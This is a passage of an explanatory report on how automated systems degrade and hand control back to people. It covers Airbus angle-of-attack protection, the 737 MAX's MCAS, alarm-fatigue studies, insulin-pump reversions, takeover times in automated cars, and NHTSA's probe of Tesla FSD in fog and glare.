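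f = (α_frozen − α_prot) / (α_max − α_prot).

When the copilot disconnected the autopilot at Mach 0.675, the limits were 4.2 and 5.8 degrees, so f was (4.5 − 4.2)/(5.8 − 4.2), or about 0.2. Both limits fall as speed rises, and at Mach 0.79 the captain had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back. If α_max falls below the frozen angle, f exceeds one and even full back stick can't stop the dive. The dive then raises the Mach number, which lowers the limits further. FAA (2017) describes this as the worst case.

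Full back stick was enough to stop the dive on this flight, but the captain had to keep pulling for most of the next hour. The computers had rejected the one working vane because it disagreed with the other two, and the fault message in the maintenance system named that vane. At 8:36 the crew switched off that vane's air data unit, which changed nothing, and switched it back on. Technicians on the ground had received the angles from all three vanes in an automatic message at 8:11. At 8:52 they wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and seven minutes later the crew switched off air data unit 2. This put the aircraft into alternate law, about 55 minutes after the dive. The captain could stop pulling, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely.

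The degraded mode was safer, but the computers had no basis for switching to it because two of their three sensors agreed. They could not announce a fault they had not detected, and the message they did produce pointed to the wrong sensor. The BFU later found no damage or contamination in any of the three sensors.

Aviation authorities already knew of a similar case, described in EASA's *Angle Of Attack Probe Conic Plates* (2013), in which all the angle-of-attack probes on an A330 blocked during a climb and the protection activated. The Lufthansa flight led to the emergency procedure and the sensor replacements mentioned in the first section. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) also required software that better detects blocked probes on the A320 family. The US Department of Transportation ordered another upgrade for certain A330s after reports that improved software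 had missed some blockages.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, they make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing corrected this with a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack is high. It operates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up.

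The original version of MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. According to FAA (2020), false data from a single sensor activated MCAS on both flights. The Lion Air sensor was a replacement that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

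Each MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which takes about nine seconds. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up with the switches on the control wheel, releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it moved the stabiliser again. If they restored only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would end each cycle one degree further nose-down, until the elevators could no longer hold the nose up.

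Two gaps kept the pilots from understanding this. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was meant to appear on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, and most had not. Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had found the error in 2017, and that a company review had concluded that the missing alert didn't affect safety. The pilots' manuals also didn't describe MCAS. In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA, saying that two Boeing technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides on pilot training, and that the manuals and training material left out MCAS as a result.

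Telling pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air accident was not enough to prevent a second crash. On the flight before that accident, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could do this, and after the accident it ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure. Flying reports that Boeing also updated the pilots' handbook to explain that a faulty MCAS could look much like a runaway stabiliser. Four months later the Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but were flying too fast to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

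The FAA then set a stricter requirement, that safe flight after a stabiliser fault must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The redesigned software meets it mainly by limiting what the function can do:

- The computers compare the two sensors, and MCAS cannot use them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises above its threshold, and it moves the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees in total.
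- It stops at a point that leaves the pilots enough elevator to control the aircraft with the column alone.
- A further filter guards against a sensor value that oscillates, as the false values did on Qantas 72.
- "AOA DISAGREE" now works on every aircraft.

If the disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors lasts for a set time, the whole speed trim system, including MCAS, stays off for the rest of the flight, according to Aviation Today (2020). This is called a latched reversion. With only two sensors, the computers can't outvote a faulty one, so they can only switch the function off. The loss is mild, since FAA tests found that the aircraft's stall behaviour met the rules with and without MCAS. Switching it off readily makes sense because false activations had killed 346 people. The comparison would still miss two sensors stuck at the same angle. At EASA's request, Boeing also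 agreed to add a third source, an angle calculated from other measurements.

Boeing at first told pilots nothing about the function. Now, when it switches off, the crew sees the alert "SPEED TRIM FAIL", which the FAA says "has no associated crew tasks".

### Why announcing everything would also fail

Every alert takes attention, and every mode pilots have to know about takes training time. Boeing wanted airlines to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator sessions, and it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required them. Boeing argued that MCAS could be left out of the manuals because it would rarely act and pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser. That argument is reasonable for a harmless function, but it was wrong for MCAS because the procedure worked only if the crew recognised the fault while several other warnings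 were going off.

The strongest evidence against extra alerts comes from experiments on false alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), people worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of them roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all or nearly none.

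When operators match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, a more sensitive monitor can lead them to respond to fewer real faults. Suppose a monitor detects a share s of real faults, and the operator answers a share r of its alerts without being able to tell which are true. The operator then responds to a share s × r of the faults. If a monitor detects 99% of faults but only 25% of its alerts are true, a matching operator responds to about 25% of the faults. If a cruder monitor detects 80% of faults and 75% of its alerts are true, the operator responds to 60%. Matching is a poor strategy when the danger is severe, since a pilot should pull up for a terrain warning even if most such warnings are false, but designers have to plan for what operators do.

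False alarms may also do more harm than missed faults. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave 32 people a tracking task and a diagnostic aid for noticing system failures. Some had an aid that was always right, and others had one that was right 60% of the time and erred either by false alarms or by misses. The aid that gave false alarms hurt overall performance more than the one that missed failures. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none.

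Frequent false alarms don't always make working professionals less responsive. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 conflict alerts at five American air traffic control centres. About 47% were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers can check an alert against the radar picture, and they often acted before it sounded. A pilot with a "PROT LOST" message has no such picture to check. False alarms are therefore likely to do the most harm where the operator has no independent evidence, as is usual after a sensor fault.

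False alarms are far more common in hospitals than in these experiments. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

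Even true alerts become useless if too many arrive together. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Industry guidance now treats more than about ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. A sensor fault tends to cause a flood because many systems use the same data and each raises its own alarm when that data is lost.

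Some alerts would give the operator nothing to do. For example, the A330 can reject an angle-of-attack source silently, and an alert about it would not call for any action. Lufthansa 1829 shows that there are options between silence and a full alert. A cockpit message based on the computers' conclusion would have identified the good vane as faulty, but a message that the vanes disagreed, giving the three angles, would have been correct.

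### Insulin pumps

Automatic insulin pumps offer good evidence of how frequent reversions affect users. People with type 1 diabetes can't produce enough insulin, so many wear a pump that delivers it continuously. In an automatic system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and the pump adjusts the dose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, so the pump must not act on a falsely high reading.

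Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2016, was the first such system on the market. When its sensor readings were missing or doubtful, it delivered a fixed dose for up to 90 minutes, based on the user's recent needs. If the problem continued, it left automatic mode, alerted the user and went back to a preprogrammed dose. It also left automatic mode for other reasons, such as delivering its maximum dose for four hours. The user often had to prick a finger and enter a blood glucose value before automatic mode would resume, and had to calibrate the sensor the same way several times a day.

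Berget and colleagues (2020), in *Six Months of Hybrid Closed Loop in the Real-World*, followed 92 children and young adults who started on this pump. The participants spent 65.5% of the time in automatic mode in the first month and 51.2% in the sixth. They were outside it for more than eight hours a day at first and nearly twelve later, though some of that time was by choice or without a sensor. Messer and colleagues (2020) report in *Real World Hybrid Closed-Loop Discontinuation* that 28 of 92 young users (30%) gave up the automatic mode within six months. They rated the calibrations, the number of alarms and the time the system took as its worst features. Lal and colleagues (2019) found at Stanford that about a third of users had stopped within a year, most often because of sensor problems.

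Newer models keep users in automatic mode for much longer. In a randomised trial of Tandem's Control-IQ system by Brown and colleagues (2019), the 112 people who received it spent a median of 90% of the time in automatic mode over six months. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) found a median of 94.2% among 9,451 users over a year, or all but about 1.4 hours a day.

| System and study | Users | Time in automatic mode |
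|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G, month 1 (Berget and colleagues) | 92 | 65.5% (mean) |
| MiniMed 670G, month 6 (Berget and colleagues) | 92 | 51.2% (mean) |
| Control-IQ, six-month trial (Brown and colleagues) | 112 | 90% (median) |
| Control-IQ, one year of ordinary use (Breton and Kovatchev) | 9,451 | 94.2% (median) |

The groups are not strictly comparable, because the 92 young people started with poorly controlled diabetes and the large Control-IQ sample includes only people who kept using the pump and uploading their data. Still, the gap is so wide that selection probably does not explain all of it. The newer system uses a sensor that needs no routine calibration, and it returns to automatic dosing by itself when readings resume. Its designers reduced the burden mainly by making reversions rarer and recovery easier, and the pump still alerts the user when it loses its sensor.

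### Interruption, standing indication or log entry

An alert should interrupt the operator if a loss changes what they must do now or makes one of their habits dangerous. If the loss matters only when something else happens, a standing indication in the normal field of view is enough. If it changes nothing for the operator during this trip, it belongs in the maintenance log.

An alert can sometimes wait. If an error grows at a rate r and the operator can tolerate an error of m, the alert can wait for part of the time m/r. The Royal Majesty drifted at about half a knot, so in the open sea it would have drifted less than 80 metres during a five-minute delay. The delay would have filtered out many of the short GPS dropouts that the officers were used to, so few false alarms would have undermined their trust in an alarm that sounded until someone silenced it. After a reversion on an airliner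 in cruise, there may be no time to spare, as on Air France 447.

| Loss | What changes for the operator | Suitable notice |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus angle-of-attack protection | Pulling the stick fully back can now stall the aircraft | Immediate interruption, then a standing indication |
| GPS position on a ship at sea | The officers must fix the position by other means | Interruption after a few minutes, and a standing mark on the map itself |
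| Glucose readings on an insulin pump | The user may have to check their glucose and adjust the dose | Standing indication at once, interruption if the loss lasts |
| Speed trim on the 737 MAX | The column feels lighter close to a stall | Standing indication |
| One of three angle-of-attack sources | Nothing yet, but the remaining pair can push the nose down | Standing indication that the sources disagree |
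| One of several spare computers | Nothing on this flight | Log entry |

Whether to announce the rejection of one angle-of-attack source is the most debatable case. A standing indication would appear on many flights where the computers had correctly rejected a faulty vane, and crews could come to ignore it. It is still worth showing when the remaining sensors control a function that can overpower the pilot. For a source that only feeds a display, a log entry would be enough.

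None of these notices helps if the controller hasn't detected the loss. The Lufthansa technicians worked out what had happened from three numbers, two of which had stayed the same while the aircraft climbed and accelerated. The crew could look up the same numbers, but only through the menus of a cockpit computer, and no procedure required them to.

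## How people perform when control is handed back to them

Even after a correct announcement, an operator has to take the controls, work out what has changed, and do the job the automation was doing a moment earlier. Psychologists have studied how well people manage this since at least the early 1980s.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial process plants, Bainbridge (1983) explained why taking over from automation is often harder than the job the automation replaced. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, mostly abnormal situations. The operator therefore faces the hardest cases with the least practice.

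Physical skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones make the output swing around the target. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one, and may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

Operators also need time to learn the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before they take over, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to take over at once must act on very little information. Watching the automation is a poor way to stay informed, because even motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

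Bainbridge also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 hid a fault in this way. Most degraded modes are graceful in this sense, but announcing them clearly answers most of her objection, because she objected to faults being hidden.

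In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that who should respond to a failure depends on the time available. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, people can work out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. For failures that develop at speeds between these, operators can "buy time" with a response they have practised until it is automatic. One such response is the procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots set a fixed pitch and thrust. The Air France 447 crew didn't use it.

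### Decisions after the automation fails

Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and didn't test handovers herself. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that helps with decisions, and then made the program fail. People with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was going on) took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out and passively received the program's results. How much control people kept while using the program strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

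In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had thirty people do a control task while a computer took over different parts of it, such as generating options, choosing one or carrying it out. Having the computer carry out the chosen option helped most while the system worked, but it made recovery worse when the system failed. A designer who considered only normal performance would therefore choose the automation that left people least able to take over.

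### Familiar and unfamiliar emergencies

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but this may not prepare them for emergencies that unfold differently from the drills. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a test by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. Eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots flew a simulator through emergencies they had practised in training. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as in training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in a form they had not met before. Geven attributed this to drills that teach the response but give no practice in recognising the emergency.

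Unlike that study, *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) reports a check of how surprised the pilots were. Twenty airline pilots practised stall recoveries in a simulator and then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Each time, a sudden tailwind took 75 knots off their airspeed in five seconds while the simulator secretly trimmed the nose up. For the unexpected stall, the pilots believed that the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions, and the stall began while they were looking down to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots got the unexpected stall first. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their surprise at 1.4 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one.

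| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it, stall expected (of 20) | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic thrust early | 11 | 6 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Pushed promptly and long enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Used the pitch trim | 9 | 3 |

In total, the pilots completed 46 of 80 steps when they expected the stall and 20 of 80 when they didn't. No pilot did better when surprised. The average time to the first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though part of the increase must come from looking away from the instruments.

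The pilots had practised these recoveries minutes earlier, so lack of recent practice doesn't explain the drop. They may still have practised too little, since they missed over 40% of the steps even with warning. Landman and colleagues accept that fully proficient pilots might resist surprise better. All 20 pilots recovered safely, losing on average only about 190 feet more in the unexpected stall than in the expected one. The trim figure is the most worrying for degraded modes, because a crew must trim by hand when automatic trim stops, as on the XL Airways flight.

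### Earlier airspeed losses on the A330 and A340

The best evidence from real flights comes from earlier airspeed losses. BEA reviewed recordings from 13 flights and compared crews' statements about 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13.

Crews found it hard to analyse the situation. In four of the 13 cases, they didn't identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and two of those crews blamed the angle-of-attack sensors instead. Some said in their statements that so many warnings made it difficult to choose a procedure. Others knew the speeds were wrong, but took the title "unreliable airspeed" to mean that the procedure was for crews who were in doubt.

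None of the crews BEA studied used the emergency manoeuvre in cruise. Air France's manual reserved it for cases where losing airspeed readings dangerously affected the flight, which pilots generally took to mean a risk of hitting terrain. They had practised it at low altitude, so they had learned to associate it with conditions absent in cruise.

Almost all the crews who heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, although the nine recorded warnings were genuine. The BEA suggests that crews didn't know how small the margin to the warning is in cruise or that the threshold depends on the Mach number. A correct alert can fail even when operators notice it, if they don't believe the danger is possible.

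All 13 crews nevertheless kept control, and apart from deliberate descents they stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. Losing the airspeed data doesn't by itself endanger the aircraft, so the crews didn't need to understand the fault fully. The greater risk was that they would make a large correction before they understood it.

In November 2003, two or more probes iced up on a TAM A330 at 36,000 feet. BEA left the flight out of the 13 because it had no crew report. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks, one of them to the stop, and the stall warning sounded several times. The crew responded by pushing hard forward. Over four minutes the load factor swung between 1.96 g and −0.26 g, enough to lift anyone without a seat belt out of their seat, although the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

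### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

In these events, the autopilot's disconnection was far more noticeable than the false speed. The BEA describes taking over manually as a trained reflex, so pilots can be flying by hand before they know why the autopilot disconnected. On Air France 447, the crew took about ten seconds to identify a problem with the airspeed.

Researchers have measured handovers most often in cars. When the automation reaches a limit, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound or a message, and the researchers time the driver's response. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers stop timing at different moments. Some stop when the driver's hands return to the wheel or when the driver presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input,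 commonly a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. The time to touch the controls hardly changes between situations, probably because touching them is largely a reflex, while the time to a deliberate input varies widely.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, counting the time to a driver's intervention. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also compared conditions within the same study:

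| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, compared with a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each.

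Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time because they use it, for instance to check their mirrors. A fast takeover can therefore indicate an emergency, and Zhang and colleagues advise against treating a short takeover time as a design target. Even a deliberate input doesn't show that the driver understands the situation, since someone can steer 2 degrees without seeing the car in the next lane.

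The delay can be thought of as the time drivers take to collect enough evidence to act. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), reviews consider models of this type the most promising and find that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving. If the evidence needed is B and it arrives at a rate r, the driver acts after a time B/r. A sensor fault gives weaker cues than an obstacle that fills the windscreen, and cues that contradict each other partly cancel out. Both effects reduce r and lengthen the delay.

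### How much time to allow

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues divide it into the takeover time and a buffer in which the driver steadies the car and carries out a manoeuvre. Studies have recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies where Liang and colleagues could calculate both parts, the takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the recommended buffer was 6 seconds.

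An average takeover time can make a time budget look safer than it is. In one experiment, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic had 7 seconds to take over and took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. If they follow a lognormal distribution, about 1.6% of these drivers would not have acted within the 7 seconds. In another study, drivers needed at least 4 seconds after their first input to keep collisions below a set rate. By that standard, 67% of the drivers would have acted too late. With a 10-second budget, the figure would be about 5%, or somewhat more if drivers responded more slowly because they had more time.

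Liang and colleagues find that drivers perform better as the time budget for taking over grows, but worse once it becomes very long, because a driver who sees no reason for an early request may treat it as a false alarm.

### Announced and silent failures

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster when a request accompanied the failure than when they had to notice the failure themselves, based on the pooled studies that tested both.

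A simple comparison across all the studies gives the opposite result, with an average of 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 seconds with one. The comparison within studies is more reliable, because the difference across studies is probably due to what drivers were asked to do. Most studies without a request told them to watch the road, while studies with one often gave them something else to do.

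Even so, 0.58 seconds probably understates the value of an announcement after a sensor fault. In the tests without a request, drivers could see something on the road that called for action, such as a stationary car, whereas a failed sensor may produce no such cue. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, and non-response should be most common when a failure is silent.

### What simulators leave out

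Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, which could make them slower to respond. They also know that researchers are studying them and that something will probably happen, which could make them faster. In 92 of the studies, the same people drove in several conditions. People take over about one second faster the second time than the first, so repetition probably shortened many of the average takeover times.

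Takeover times from real cars don't settle the matter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, less than half the average in the pooled studies. Those drivers were probably mostly test drivers watching the road for faults, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly a customer reading messages would take over. In studies of ordinary driving, drivers often intervene without any request to time them from. The naturalistic study times the driver's first action relative to the moment when the car logged that its automation had switched off.

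Crashes depend on the slowest responses, and average response times are of little use for predicting how a driver who has fallen asleep will respond. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't support a general rule about how much time is safe. The simulator studies are better evidence for the direction of an effect, such as worse performance when holding a phone, than for its size on the road.

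### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Varied practice may prepare pilots for new versions of the faults they have practised but do little for other faults. In one study, twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator of an unfamiliar propeller aircraft. Ten knew exactly what would fail and repeated it, while the other ten got the failures in mixed order and at first knew only that something would fail. The pilots with mixed practice took longer to identify the faults, but in a surprise test they understood and handled a new combination of the same faults better. They had no clear advantage in another test, in which the airspeed indicator gradually began to read low.

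Landman (2023) reports that pilots who had flown into stalls themselves during training pushed the nose down less aggressively in a surprise test than pilots who had started each exercise at the point of recovery. The first group also felt more time pressure. They were better at recognising the signs of a stall, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Researchers are still working out what such training should include. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026) aimed to identify which events pilots find most unexpected and how they manage them. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to include general strategies as well as specific drills.

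Giving operators more time to take over helps up to a point, but a sensor usually fails without notice, so the controller has to provide that time by keeping the machine safe after the fault. At 120 km/h a car covers 333 metres in ten seconds. If it has just lost its long-range sensor and had scanned only 150 metres of clear road, it would have to brake at about 3.7 m/s² to stay within that distance, and it would stop after nine seconds. A car that can give its driver ten seconds under those conditions can therefore already stop without the driver.

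**A continuous display of confidence.** Zhang and colleagues found that lights or similar displays at the edge of the driver's view, showing the state of the automation or the surroundings, barely changed the average takeover time. This is weak evidence against such displays, because they should mainly improve what drivers know when they take over, and the studies measured speed. A few studies found that drivers who could anticipate a takeover request were about half a second faster. It is doubtful that people would keep looking at the display, since Bainbridge expected operators to ignore a screen if the automation hardly ever failed.

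The experiments by Endsley and her colleagues give the most direct support for keeping the person engaged. In cars, the model by Zhang and colleagues predicts that drivers who must watch the road take over in 1.62 seconds on average, compared with 2.15 seconds for drivers who may do something else. But drivers in experiments seldom have to watch for hours, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on sustained attention suggests that this advantage would shrink on a long motorway journey.

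Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that isn't practical. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because people seldom have to take them over. Hand-flying an A330 on a normal day keeps a pilot's basic skills fresh but gives no practice with roll control in alternate 2, so airlines have to provide that in the simulator.

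## Driving systems that lose their view of the road

A driver's slow takeover is dangerous only if the car depends on the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines when it does in standard J3016 by sorting driving automation into levels. Level 0 has no sustained automation. The other levels divide the work as follows.

| Level | What the automation does | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the automation can't continue |
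|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Driver | Driver, at once |
| 3 | Does all the driving under stated conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving under stated conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Car | Car |

An automated driving system is designed to work only under stated conditions, such as motorways in dry weather or the streets of one city. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain. A fog bank can take a car outside its domain within seconds.

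A Level 2 car may steer, brake and change lanes for an hour without help, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout and notice whatever the car misses, so J3016 doesn't require the system to detect its own limits or give notice before it stops working. At Level 3 the driver may look away, so the car has to detect when it can't continue and ask the driver to take over in time. At Level 4 the passengers may be asleep or the car may be empty, so the system can't rely on anyone to take over.

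If nobody takes over, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. "Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can achieve in the circumstances, which may still be considerable on a motorway without a hard shoulder.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Because glare, fog and airborne dust can obscure a camera's view, Tesla sent its cars software, called a "degradation detection system", that is meant to recognise a poor view and warn the driver. The software does the same job as the A330's monitors for blocked airspeed probes, but it has no second kind of sensor to compare the cameras with.

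The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating this software in October 2024 (PE24031) after four crashes, including one in which a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a stage that often precedes a recall. By then it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million.

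NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase, concludes that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. From Tesla's answers, NHTSA identified other crashes in similar surroundings where the driver got no alert or got one too late. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

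Tesla began developing an improved version of the software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. It estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Presumably the other six would have happened anyway. Tesla has the most to gain from a high estimate, and "might have affected" is a much weaker claim than "would have prevented". In its opening summary for the new phase, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated software and adds six more recent incidents for analysis. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

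The nine crashes are good evidence that the detector can miss ordinary conditions, but they don't give a failure rate. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. There is also no public count of the times the software recognised fog and warned the driver properly.

### Where the seconds go

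On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests. One of them, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), divides the delay between a blinded camera and a warned driver into intervals that Tesla has to measure or estimate:

- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage
- from the first detection until the driver gets an alert
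- from the alert until the system disengages

NHTSA also wants to know whether the car brakes or steers before it hands over, and which conditions the system can't recognise at all.

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when low sun blinds its cameras, 200 m before a stationary vehicle. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² takes 90 m, so braking must start within 110 m, or 3.7 seconds. Drivers in the pooled takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, which leaves the software less than a second to recognise the glare and issue the alert. If recognising the glare takes two seconds and alerting the driver takes another half-second, the driver brakes with 43 m left and hits the vehicle at about 22 m/s.

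If the car instead starts to brake gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it detects the glare, a driver who responds exactly as before takes over at 24 m/s with 54 m to go, and the impact speed drops to about 4 m/s. Without help from the car, a driver who reacted a second faster would still hit the vehicle at 13 m/s. The question about braking before the handover is therefore one of the most important in the letter.

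In the same example, an alert one second before impact would mean that the software had used up more than five seconds. No driver could make up for that delay, however closely they watched the screen.

A car that brakes early whenever the sun is low will annoy its driver and may surprise the one behind. NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, along with counts of correct and false detections and any tradeoffs Tesla observed. It also asks for the decision thresholds of two generations of the detector. A designer needs these numbers for a threshold table like the one for iced probes, and they would show whether Tesla made driving smoother by making warnings slower or less frequent.

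### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to act. It has also asked whether drivers can swipe alerts away.

The new alert is weak by the standards for airliners, which require even a yellow caution to reach the crew through two senses. Its colour also suggests that the response can wait, whereas a driver whose car has lost sight of the road ahead may have to act within a second or two. In the few car studies that tested it, sound saved drivers 1.41 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels 42 m.

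Tesla may have had a defensible reason for a quieter alert. If most of the chimes were false, drivers would have learned to ignore them, and they might have kept some trust in a quieter one. It would be better to make the detector more accurate, or to let the car slow down while it waits for a better view. Tesla's answer to NHTSA should show which of these it tried, if the agency publishes it.

Tesla uses a cabin camera to check that the driver's eyes are on the road, but according to Digital Trends (2026), the owner's manual warns that this check does not work when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes. Low sun can therefore disable the car's view of the road and its view of the driver at the same time, because it can blind the road cameras and also prompts drivers to wear sunglasses.

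### What the driver can be expected to notice

Tesla maintains that the driver is in charge. It has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Associated Press). Ott's article covers a separate investigation into traffic violations, but the argument is stronger here because a driver can see fog through the windscreen and so has independent evidence of the problem. Operators in most of the aviation cases lacked such evidence; a pilot can't see ice inside a pitot tube, for example.

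The driver can't tell how well the cameras are working, though. A person who can see the tail lights ahead through haze will reasonably assume that the car can too, especially if it has handled everything else for the past hour. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

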